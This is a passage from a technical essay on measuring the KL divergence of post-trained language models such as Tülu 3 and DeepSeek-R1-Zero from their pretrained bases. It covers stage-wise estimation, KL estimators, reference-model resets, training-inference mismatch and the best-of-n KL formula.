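Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers and has no KL term. The DPO loss compares the log-ratio of a preferred answer with that of a rejected one, both relative to the fine-tuned checkpoint. The reinforcement-learning stage penalizes KL from the DPO checkpoint, so a KL curve from that stage starts at zero however far the DPO checkpoint is from Llama. None of these quantities is the KL from the pretrained base, and adding the stage KLs doesn't give it either, as the toy pipeline showed.

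For Tülu 3, Re and colleagues compared the models at one step in this chain, the DPO checkpoint against the fine-tuned one, on answers of up to 256 tokens. The prompts came from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chat requests. The paper shows the KL only as a point on a plot.

"Base model" does not always mean the pretrained model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how the geometry of internal representations, rather than KL, changes in Tülu 3.1, a later release of the same chain. When it evaluates the reinforcement-learning stage, it uses "base model" to mean the DPO checkpoint, which is two training stages after Llama.

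*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a KL of 0.082 nats per token between another model and its reference model after training with length-normalized DPO, the variant Tülu 3 also used. Eight random seeds gave values from 0.071 to 0.093. Over 256 tokens, 0.082 would come to 21 nats. However, this was measured on the reference answers to an information-extraction task, not the model's own outputs, and drift on other tasks may be larger, according to the paper. The result suggests only that a DPO stage could contribute tens of nats on a long answer. It isn't an estimate for Tülu 3, and none of these publications measures Tülu 3's distance from Llama 3.1.

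### A procedure for the whole chain

Call Llama 3.1 P₀ and the checkpoints after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning P₁, P₂ and P₃. The measurement then takes seven steps.

1. Choose the prompts and the maximum answer length before looking at any results. Keep different kinds of prompt in separate sets.
2. Write down exactly what text each model receives for each prompt, including the chat template and any system prompt.
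3. Sample at least two answers per prompt from P₃, at temperature 1 with no truncation, and store the token IDs as well as the text.
4. Compute the log-probability of every sampled token under all four models.
5. For each answer, add up the token log-ratios separately for each stage: log(P₁/P₀), log(P₂/P₁) and log(P₃/P₂). Their sum is the log-ratio of the final model to the base.
6. Average the answers to each prompt, then average over prompts. Compute the confidence interval from the spread of the prompt averages.
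7. Report the total and the three stage terms for each prompt set, with the share of answers that reached the length limit.

The stage terms are averages over final outputs, so they add up exactly. Each also has a direct meaning:

E [ log(Pₖ(y)/Pₖ₋₁(y)) ] = KL(P₃||Pₖ₋₁) − KL(P₃||Pₖ), with y drawn from P₃.

A stage's term is therefore the amount by which it brought the model closer to the final system. It can be negative if a later stage undid some of its changes. The formula also lets us use full next-token distributions for the middle stages, by computing both KLs exactly at each prefix and subtracting. However, the results in the GPT-2 section give little reason to expect a large gain when the models are this far apart.

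The estimate takes little compute. With 512 prompts, two answers each and 512 tokens per answer, there are about 524,000 tokens to score. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to score them, which takes a few minutes on one modern GPU. Sampling the answers takes longer, but only the final model has to do it.

Numerical precision can change log-ratios considerably. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports the preference margin, which DPO builds from log-ratios, for the same 20 pairs of answers at two precisions. It was 7.519 in 4-bit and 2.987 in 16-bit, a factor of 2.5. Re and colleagues sampled in 32-bit precision. If the deployed system runs in 4 bits, the 4-bit model is the right P₃, but rounding the other checkpoints too would change what the log-ratios compare.

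A related error arises if one program samples the answers and another scores them with slightly different probabilities. Suppose the answers come from P′ but the scores come from P₃. The average log-ratio is then

KL(P′||P₀) − KL(P′||P₃),

so the estimate is too low for the system that actually wrote the answers. Scoring a few hundred answers in both programs gives an estimate of the second term.

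The same steps would work on Olmo 3 7B, a newer open model for which *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 checkpoints. Six went through reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so the KL of that one stage is their end-to-end KL. The measurement also has to specify which pretrained checkpoint counts as the base. The developers trained Olmo 3 on 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion from a different mix, and then extended its context to 65,000 tokens. Starting the measurement before the last two steps would count part of pretraining as part of the post-training pipeline.

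### How to put the request to the base model

A chat model receives a request inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Llama 3.1's base model was not trained on Tülu 3's template. The log-ratio includes only the response tokens, but the base model's probabilities for those tokens depend on the prompt, so KL(P₃||P₀) is undefined until we choose what prompt to give the base model, P₀.

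Published work on open chains has used two conventions for prompting the models. Re and colleagues gave both models in each pair identical token IDs, including the template, which makes sense when both have learned the template. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study of output diversity across the four released stages of OLMo-2-7B, gave the base model the raw prompt and gave the later stages the prompt in their own template. A third option is a few-shot prompt, which puts several example exchanges before the request.

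| What the base model reads | What the total then includes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chat template | everything, including learning the template | unfamiliar markers can make the base model's predictions erratic |
| The request as plain text | everything except the template's effect on the base model | the wording around the request is arbitrary |
| Example exchanges, then the request | only what the examples fail to elicit | the examples may already imitate the deployed system |

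The markers in Tülu 3's template are made of ordinary characters, so the base model can at least process them as unusual text. Some other templates use reserved tokens that may never have appeared in pretraining, and a base model's predictions after such a token could be close to arbitrary.

How many nats can an unfamiliar format cost? Suppose the final model always answers the request, while the base model answers it with probability s and otherwise drifts off, perhaps into a second user message or a web page about chatbots. Let Q* be the base model's distribution restricted to texts that do answer. Then

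KL(P₃||P₀) = log(1/s) + KL(P₃||Q*).

The first term is like the KL of a filter, and one can estimate it by sampling the base model and counting how often it answers. If the base model answers one time in five, the term is 1.6 nats, and if it answers one time in a thousand, 6.9 nats. Getting the base model to answer therefore adds little KL compared with the tens of nats that a long answer can accumulate. Formatting spread through the text, such as headings, bulleted lists and polite openings, probably adds more, and it remains in the second term.

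Whether formatting dominates Tülu 3's total is an empirical question, and it needs no new samples. Take two ways of presenting the request to the base model, c₁ and c₂. The difference between the resulting KLs is

KL with c₁ − KL with c₂ = E [ log P₀(y|c₂) − log P₀(y|c₁) ], with y drawn from P₃.

The final model's probabilities cancel in the difference between totals, so only the base model has to score the answers again. The difference falls entirely in the fine-tuning term, because the three later checkpoints are given the template in every case. If the total is much lower with the few-shot prompt than with the template, a large part of the fine-tuning term came from behaviour that a few examples can produce in the base model without training.

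The few-shot figure therefore also depends on who wrote the examples. If they are Tülu 3's own answers, the base model copies Tülu 3's style, and the KL falls because the reference has changed. Writing the examples in advance, without looking at Tülu 3's outputs, avoids this. Even then, the figure measures only how far the system is from what someone could get out of the base model by prompting. The plain-text prompt is a better default for the end-to-end KL because it gives the base model the user's request and none of the developers' later work.

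Picking the format that gives the lowest total after seeing all three would bias the result downward. One alternative is to use all three at once. Let M be the base model with one of the three formats chosen at random for each answer, so that M(y) is the average of the three probabilities. As with the mixture of candidate systems, this costs at most log 3, so KL(P₃||M) is no more than 1.10 nats above the lowest of the three KLs. On a total of tens of nats that is a small price for not having to choose. (The average has to be over the probabilities of whole answers. Averaging their logarithms would just average the three KLs.)

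### Tokens, endings and length limits

All four models in the Tülu 3 chain can score the same Llama token IDs, which avoids the worst tokenizer problems. But fine-tuning software sometimes adds a few token slots, for instance for padding. If P₃ gives those slots any nonzero probability and P₀ lacks them, the KL is formally infinite. Blocking the extra slots when sampling from P₃ and rescaling the other probabilities fixes this with practically no downside.

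Storing token IDs matters because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model sometimes generates an unusual split, and retokenizing the saved text then produces a different sequence from the one the model sampled, so the scores are for the wrong sequence. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between token sequences is at least as large as the KL between texts.

For two models with different tokenizers, only the KL between their distributions over texts makes sense. Each model's probability for a text is a sum over all the ways of splitting it into tokens, so scoring one split gives a lower bound. Scoring only one split under each model can make the log-ratio too high or too low. *I've Seen How This Goes* measures per byte instead of per token, because the number of tokens per byte depends on the tokenizer. This makes the units comparable but doesn't include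 the probability of the other splits.

A missing space can also inflate the estimate. A plain-text prompt might end with "Answer:", after which the base model gives most of its probability to tokens that begin with a space. Tülu 3's answer follows a line break in the template, so its first token usually has no space. If the final model gives that token a probability of 0.3 and the base model gives it 0.0003, the missing space adds 6.9 nats, as much as in the example where the base model answers once in a thousand tries. Ending the plain-text prompt with a line break removes most of the problem.

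The last token can be an even bigger problem, because after a complete answer a chat model puts most of its probability on a token that ends the text, while the base model may be more likely to continue with another question. If the chat model gives the end token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it one in a million, this token alone contributes 13.7 nats, the same as 137 tokens at 0.1 nats each. Some of that is a real difference in behaviour, since the base model wouldn't have stopped. But if it would have started a new line with "Question:", most people would say that it had finished its answer too.

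To count that as stopping, one can list the stop signals in advance and cut both models' outputs at the first signal. The base model's probability of stopping at that point is then the sum of the probabilities of all the signals, where the probability of a multi-token signal is the product of its token probabilities. Treating different signals as the same outcome can lower the KL but cannot raise it. Reporting the log-ratio of the ending separately is the simplest way to show readers how much of the total depends on this rule.

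An answer that reaches the length limit has no ending to score, so its log-ratio covers only the tokens it contains. The average over answers is the correct KL for a system that cuts answers off at that length. Summing only the first n token log-ratios in each answer before averaging gives the KL for a limit of n, so a single run with a long limit is more informative than one that stops at 256 tokens. A run with a limit of 2,048 tokens also gives the KL at 256, which can be compared with a shorter measurement, and shows how quickly the total is still growing.

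### The total depends on the prompts

Tülu 3's KL divergence from Llama 3.1 varies with the request, because each training stage concentrated on certain kinds of request. The reinforcement-learning stage used mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, so its term is probably larger on a word problem than on a request for a birthday poem. In the Qwen3 measurements described with the toy pipeline, one trained model's KL was ten times larger on chemistry than on mathematics.

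In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the strongest evidence that KL on one kind of prompt can still be informative about others. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability. Forgetting increased with the KL from the starting model on the new task's prompts, regardless of the training method.

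Training large models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tested rival explanations of forgetting on a small image classifier. The classifier had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, so many different distributions over labels were equally correct. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in performance on pictures of clothing, which the classifier had learned earlier. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve and recorded R², the share of the variance in forgetting that the curve explains.

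| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting model \|\| trained model) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained model \|\| starting model) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The same kind of fit reached 0.71 for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and note that the fit's errors average zero. That is weak support, since this is true of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term. Some of the scatter could equally come from kinds of forgetting that KL on the new task doesn't capture. They also say the relationship is untested at the scale of frontier models.

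The best predictor in the table uses the opposite direction from the end-to-end KL, KL(P₃||P₀). This opposite direction suits a measure of forgetting because it grows when a model stops producing some of its earlier outputs, whereas KL(P₃||P₀) barely increases. If training removes outputs that made up 1% of a model's samples and leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged, KL(trained||starting) is only 0.01 nats, while KL(starting||trained) is infinite.

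The Tülu chain has a possible case of this. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* compared Tülu 3.1's DPO checkpoint with the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, on problems from a mathematics competition. The reinforcement-learning model solved more problems with 16 attempts at each, but the DPO checkpoint solved more with 256. This suggests that the DPO checkpoint could still occasionally find solutions that had become too rare in the later model. Measuring such losses along the whole chain would also require sampling from Llama 3.1 and scoring its outputs under the later checkpoints, which would give a separate measurement to report alongside the end-to-end KL.

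*RL's Razor* also gives a reason to expect that supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of Tülu 3's total. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods at equal accuracy. The two that trained on the model's own samples moved it much less in KL than the two that trained on a fixed set of answers. One of the first two just fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, so the difference came from the source of the answers rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning uses answers from people and other models, while its reinforcement-learning stage uses its own samples. However, the experiment started from an instruction-tuned model, and a model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation might behave differently.

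A sensible set of measurements for Tülu 3 would cover ordinary chat requests, unseen problems of the kinds used in reinforcement learning, and plain text such as the opening paragraphs of web pages. The plain text shows how far the changes reach beyond chat. If all four models continue it without a template, there is also little question of how to prompt the base model, but a chat service doesn't use the checkpoints this way. A combined average should weight each set by its share of the requests that the deployed system receives. If the total were 60 nats on chat and 20 on plain text, equal weights would give 40 nats, but a service where 99% of requests are chat and the rest are plain text would average 59.6.

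## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning: what the logged KL measures

Most reinforcement-learning software logs a figure labelled "KL" at every training step. It is usually a per-token average, measured on that step's training prompts against whichever reference model the run is using at the time, rather than the total distance from the base model. Converting it into an end-to-end KL also requires knowing how long the answers were, which model produced them and whether the reference has changed.

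DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the logged KL initially came close to an end-to-end KL. The company trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each. If the first reference model was the starting model, as is usual, the KL logged over the first 400 steps was measured from the pretrained base. DeepSeek then replaced the reference model.

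### From tokens to answers

In GRPO, the software computes k3 for each token from the probabilities that the policy (the model under training) and the reference give it. It then averages within each answer and across answers:

logged KL = average over answers of [ (1/length) × Σₙ k3ₙ ].

The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probabilities of whole answers. Read literally, this would be the version of k3 that failed on the GPT-2 texts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applies k3 to single tokens instead, and so does *RLAX* (2025), which describes a training system that implements the original GRPO.

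Even for single tokens, k3 can produce spikes. Suppose the policy draws a token to which it gives a probability of one in a million and the reference gives 0.5. The k3 value for that token is about 500,000. In a batch of 512 answers with 8,000 tokens each, this one token adds 0.12 nats to the average over all tokens, which might otherwise be 0.01. Its k1 value is only −13.1, which hardly changes the average. Logging k1 as well therefore shows whether a spike comes from a few tokens or from a real change in the model.

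An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 80 nats over an 8,000-token answer, and to 328 nats over 32,768 tokens, R1-Zero's initial length limit. Answers tend to get longer during this kind of training, and R1-Zero's lengthened sharply at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. If the average answer grows from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens while the per-token KL stays at 0.01 nats, the logged curve is flat but the KL per answer rises from 10 to 80 nats.

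The averaging rule also matters. If one answer has 1,000 tokens and a total KL of 50 nats, and another has 9,000 tokens and a total of 90 nats, the average KL per answer is 70 nats and the average length is 5,000 tokens.

| Averaging rule | Logged figure | Logged figure × average length |
|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then across answers | 0.030 | 150 |
| Over all tokens in the batch | 0.014 | 70 |
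| Sum divided by a fixed length of 16,000, then across answers | 0.0044 | 22 |

An average over all tokens converts exactly to the total KL when multiplied by the average length from the same batch. The fixed-length version also converts exactly, but the multiplier is the fixed length (0.0044 × 16,000 ≈ 70). The within-answer average can't be converted without more information. Multiplying it by the average length gives the true KL minus the covariance between an answer's length and its KL per token (−80 in this example).

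All three rules are in use, at least for the training loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages within each answer first. *A Comedy of Estimators* divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and *ENIGMA* (2025) uses a GRPO variant that divides by the maximum answer length. A log can follow a different rule from the loss, so anyone reusing the figure has to check the code that prints it. Printing the summed log-ratio of each answer would remove the need to know which rule the log follows.

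Another limitation is that the KL is logged on training prompts. R1-Zero trained on mathematics, programming and logic questions, and went through its question set 1.6 times. For the reasons given in the Tülu 3 section, the KL is probably larger on such questions than on ordinary requests. Some runs also drop questions during training. In Zhang and Zhang (2026), *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, for example, the optimizer uses a question only if the sampled group contains both right and wrong answers. If the KL is averaged over only the remaining questions, the set it covers changes as the model improves.

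### A correct value can come with the wrong gradient

A training run logs a KL value and uses a KL gradient to keep the policy near the reference. An estimator that is right for one of these purposes can be wrong for the other.

The policy's parameters affect the KL through the probabilities in the log-ratio and through how often each text is sampled, and the full gradient has a term for each. Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which doesn't track how the parameters affect the sampling of tokens. Putting the estimator directly into the loss therefore gives only the first term. If the estimate is instead subtracted from the reward as a fixed number, the reinforcement-learning update gives only the second.

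For k1, the first term averages to zero. The gradient of k1 is the gradient of log P(y), and its average under P is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. So k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, while k1 in the loss gives only noise that averages to zero.

The yes/no example shows what happens to k3 when the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the reference does so with probability 0.5. The single parameter is the policy's log-odds of "yes". A positive gradient means training lowers the log-odds, moving the policy back toward the reference. The last column gives the language-model training results from *A Comedy of Estimators*.

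| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the yes/no example | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.198 | – |
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | stable |
| k3 in both | 0.198 | better scores than k3 in the loss |

With k3 in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign here, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, the 0.400 is exactly the gradient of KL(reference || policy), whereas the value of k3 estimates KL(policy || reference). In longer texts, the same holds at each prefix, but the gradient leaves out how early tokens affect which prefixes come up later.

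*A Comedy of Estimators* first checks the gradients in a toy model of binary sequences, which is simple enough to compute the exact gradient. The probability of each symbol depends on how many ones came before it. Over 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, the gradient estimate had little bias with k1 in the reward and the most bias with k3 in the reward.

The language-model experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on competition mathematics with penalty strengths β from 0.05 to 1. Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model and served as its own reference, so in that run the training KL and the end-to-end KL start from the same model. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave average relative improvements over k3 in the loss of 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the improvement was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on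 the sciences (3.7%).

The paper attributes the gains to the unbiased gradient, but they could also come from a weaker pull toward the reference. In the yes/no example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard at the same β, and in the experiments a larger β consistently lowered the scores. The k3-in-loss models also had a lower KL(reference || policy), which is consistent with a stronger pull. Comparing the two placements at equal measured KL, rather than equal β, would separate these explanations.

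A run with k1 in the loss can still log an unbiased estimate of how far the policy has moved, even though the penalty has no effect on average.

### Using more of the next-token distribution

TIKE, Wang and colleagues' top-k estimator from the GPT-2 section, saves memory by summing over only the likeliest tokens. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the exact error of the variant that merges all other tokens into one category, the tail. It falls short of the full KL by

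(probability of the tail) × (KL between the two models' distributions within the tail),

where the probability is that of the model on the left of the KL. If the tail has a probability of 0.001 and the distributions within it differ by 1 nat, the shortfall is 0.001 nats per token. That seems negligible, but over 8,000 tokens it comes to 8 nats.

*EMA Policy Gradient* presents a top-k estimator whose values and gradients are unbiased for any k. One simple way to make the values unbiased is to sum exactly over the top k tokens and add the sampled token's log-ratio when that token lies outside them. On average, the added term equals the missing part of the sum.

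For training, a lower-variance estimator may not help much. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a worked example. The paper compares three estimators of the gradient of the KL between the two. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator was more complex but brought no measurable gain.

In that experiment, summing over the whole vocabulary at each prefix helped, but correcting for how earlier tokens affect later prefixes did not. The estimator that worked best uses the same sum as the Rao-Blackwellized one but omits the correction, which makes it simpler but biased. The estimator that used only the sampled tokens was noisier and controlled the KL less well. The experiment also compared gradients by their effect on training, so it doesn't contradict the variance reductions that Re and colleagues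 measured for KL values.

### Tokens from an older policy

To save time, developers often sample a large batch of answers and then make several updates with it. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches. By the time it reached the last batch, the policy had been updated 15 times since generating the answers. In asynchronous training, where sampling and updating run in parallel, the gap can be larger. Zhang and Zhang tested delays of up to 128 updates.

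The documentation of `k3_kl_token_estimate` in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, says the k3 estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the policy whose probabilities go into the formula. With tokens from any other source, the result is still nonnegative, but it no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

Suppose that in the yes/no example an older policy, which answered "yes" 70% of the time, wrote the samples.

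| Source of the samples | Average k1 | Average k3 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Older policy | −0.071 | 0.818 |
| Older policy, with importance weights | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The true values are 0.368 nats for KL(policy || reference) and 0.511 nats for KL(reference || policy), so the k3 figure of 0.818 matches neither. The k1 figure is also wrong, but it can be interpreted because it equals KL(older || reference) − KL(older || current). A negative k1 average is also a visible sign of error, while k3 is never negative, so its error is easier to miss.

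The importance weights in the last row multiply each sample's contribution by its current probability divided by its old one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* applies this correction to k3 at each token and describes the result as an unbiased KL estimate. The correction also makes the gradient of the penalty unbiased, which the company credits with more stable training. Without the weights, tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference can have an arbitrarily large effect on the update.

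However, token weights correct only the choice of the next token and leave the distribution of prefixes unchanged. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about a similar ratio. The corrected estimate is therefore the KL between next-token distributions on prefixes sampled from the older policy, while the token chain rule requires prefixes sampled from the current policy.

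Correcting the prefixes as well would require the ratio for the whole answer so far, which is unstable for the same reason as whole-text k3. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weights for 8,000-token answers routinely differ by a factor of about 90. For measurement, saving the checkpoint and sampling new answers from it is much easier.

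A KL penalty also seems most useful when samples are stale. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a number puzzle with samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training became unstable without a KL term, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss kept it stable, even though both give biased gradients in this setting. A penalty can evidently stabilize training even when its logged value is a poor measurement of the KL divergence.

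### Two programs running the same weights

Even fresh samples may come from a slightly different distribution than the one assumed in computing the logged KL. Developers usually sample with a fast inference program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training program, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the two programs, running the same Qwen3-8B weights, sometimes gave the highest probability to different tokens after the same prefix.

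The KL between the training and inference programs can be zero, but only if they do identical arithmetic. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) logged this KL while training a model on grade-school mathematics problems. With the standard 16-bit format BF16, the KL stayed above zero throughout. After the researchers installed matching routines in both programs, it was exactly zero, and the model reached higher rewards.

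The effect of this on end-to-end KL depends on answer length. The Tülu 3 section showed that if one program samples the answers and another scores them, the average log-ratio is too low by the KL between the two programs' distributions. A gap of 0.0005 nats per token (an assumed figure) would lower the estimate by 4 nats over 8,000 tokens. That is small compared with 80 nats, but not compared with the KL of a lightly trained model.

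Besides rounding, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sampling settings and retokenized text as sources of the gap between the training and inference programs. For instance, an inference program may draw tokens from a truncated distribution but report their probabilities before truncation. According to the same paper, the numerical part of the gap stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to stale weights grows with the size of the updates. The gap can also widen in large models that send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that the two programs can choose different experts for identical input, so DeepSeek records the choices made during sampling and reuses them in training.

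The mismatch can also make the deployed system worse. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), the weights that work best in the training program may not work best in the inference program, and correcting the gradient can't fix this. The paper recommends using another 16-bit format, FP16, to reduce the mismatch itself.

Because of these discrepancies, the logs also contain other KL figures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* computes a per-token KL from the sampling policy to the current one, and excludes below-average answers whose KL exceeds a threshold from the policy update. This KL measures how outdated the samples are. It could stay near zero for an entire run while the policy moved hundreds of nats from the base model.

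Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* builds the discrepancy into the objective by making the sampler itself the reference for the KL penalty. At each prefix, the ideal new policy multiplies the sampler's probability for each token by exp(A/β) and rescales. Here A is the token's advantage, meaning how much it raises the expected reward. Taking logarithms gives an equation for every token:

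β log(new probability / sampler's probability) = A − constant.

The method fits this equation by least squares to answers generated by the sampler. The sampler's probabilities enter only through a logarithm, so the method needs no importance weights, and it handles outdated model weights and numerical differences together. The unknown constant becomes β times the next-token KL from the sampler to the policy. Drawing a few extra tokens from the sampler at each prefix can give an unbiased estimate of that KL. Replacing negative estimates with zero would introduce bias, as it would for logged k1 values.

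The proposal is theoretical so far, and Zhang leaves large-scale tests to later work. If developers adopt it, their logs will contain even less information about the base model, because the method has no separate reference model and the sampler changes throughout training.

### References that move

Replacing the reference with the current policy is common practice. DeepSeek did it every 400 steps in R1-Zero's 10,400-step training run, and the company's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024) does it each time the reward model gets new training data. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training proceeds, and the updates shrink. The paper therefore resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes the same technique under the name ProRL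 and adds that runs with a fixed reference tend to stall after a few hundred steps.

When the reference is reset to the current policy, the logged KL drops to zero because the two are now the same model. The reset doesn't change the policy, so the policy's KL from the base model stays the same.

In a small example with several resets, the base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Each round of training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with β set so that the odds of a correct answer triple. The reference is then reset.

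| After round | Probability of a correct answer | KL from the round's reference | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.144 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 1.191 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 1.758 |

The logged KL rises from zero in each round and never exceeds 0.144 nats. Its peaks get smaller after the second round, while the KL from the base model keeps growing. The four peaks add up to only 0.439 nats, a quarter of the true total, for the reason given with the toy pipeline.

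Resets also weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies a correct answer's odds by exp(1/β), so four rounds multiply them by exp(4/β), as one round with β/4 would. Zhang and Zhang prove in general that T exact rounds with penalty strength β equal one round with β/T. Real runs don't reach the optimum between resets, so this rule describes a limit. For R1-Zero, β was only 0.001, so even without resets the objective would have allowed log-ratios of up to about 1,000 nats for a reward difference of 1. The learning rate and the number of steps probably limited the model's movement more than the penalty did.

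Developers can have a strong incentive to reset the reference model during training. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments, their method averaged 46.6 on five mathematics benchmarks with regular resets and 33.0 with a fixed reference. A published KL curve from a successful long run may therefore well measure divergence from a reference that changed during training.

Some references move continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a running average of the policy's recent weights as its reference. When the policy changes at a steady pace, the average trails it by a roughly constant amount, so the logged KL can level off while the policy continues to move away from the base model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline for models trained from scratch has no separate reference, and its penalty measures KL from the policy snapshot that generated the current samples.

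Other runs drop the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* recounts that the developers of DAPO, a GRPO variant, argued against any KL term so that the model could explore further and training would use less memory. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Without a reference model in memory, the software cannot compute a KL from the base, and any "KL" still in the log compares recent versions of the policy with each other.

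The training pipeline can also make a log irrelevant to the released model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, all from the same pretrained checkpoint. It then trained the final model on the specialists' answers and ran another round of reinforcement learning. The specialists' logs are for models other than the released one, and the final round's log starts after the training on the specialists' answers.

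A developer who wants the end-to-end KL of such a run can keep the pretrained checkpoint and use it to score a batch of fresh answers every few hundred steps. This requires one additional pass over each batch and no change to the training method. The resulting curve doesn't drop when the reference changes, and its last point is an end-to-end measurement if the prompts are representative.

Benchmark scores give a lower bound on the KL of a finished run even when its checkpoints are unavailable. R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By the event bound from the first section, its KL from the starting model on those problems averages at least 0.96 nats per answer, however often DeepSeek reset the reference. The true figure could easily be a hundred times larger, because the bound reflects only whether the final answer is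 right, not how the thousands of tokens before it changed.

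## Best-of-n sampling: the published formula, its correction and its use

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone and changes which answer the user sees. Since no network reports the probability of the selected answer, researchers have mostly relied on a formula that needs only n:

KL(best-of-n || sampled model) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The published formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues took it from the appendix of a 2020 paper on summarization. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that treat it as an equality, but it is exact only in an idealized case. It also measures divergence from the model that generated the n answers, which is seldom the pretrained base.

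### Where the formula comes from

Give every possible answer a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's samples that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, so that no two draws tie, the percentile of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The best of n draws has a percentile of at most u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1 everywhere. The log-ratio of an answer at percentile u is the logarithm of that density:

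log n + (n − 1) log u.

The KL is the average of this over selected answers. For a selected answer, uⁿ is uniform between 0 and 1, so its logarithm averages −1. Therefore log u averages −1/n, and the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation also shows that the log-ratio varies little. Its maximum is log n, its average is (n − 1)/n below that, and its standard deviation is also (n − 1)/n, which is less than one nat. Best-of-n therefore behaves much like a quantilizer. With n = 60,000, the KL is 10 nats, but no output becomes more than 60,000 times as likely. So an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model has a probability below 1 in 16,000 under best-of-n, whereas the event bound for a KL of 10 nats allows a probability of about one half.

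### When answers repeat

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL when outputs are discrete, as a language model's texts are. Each text occupies an interval of percentiles as wide as its probability. Keeping only the text discards the position within that interval, and by the data-processing inequality this cannot raise the KL. In the toy pipeline, best-of-2 had a stage KL of 0.172 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

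Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The KL is therefore

log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ),

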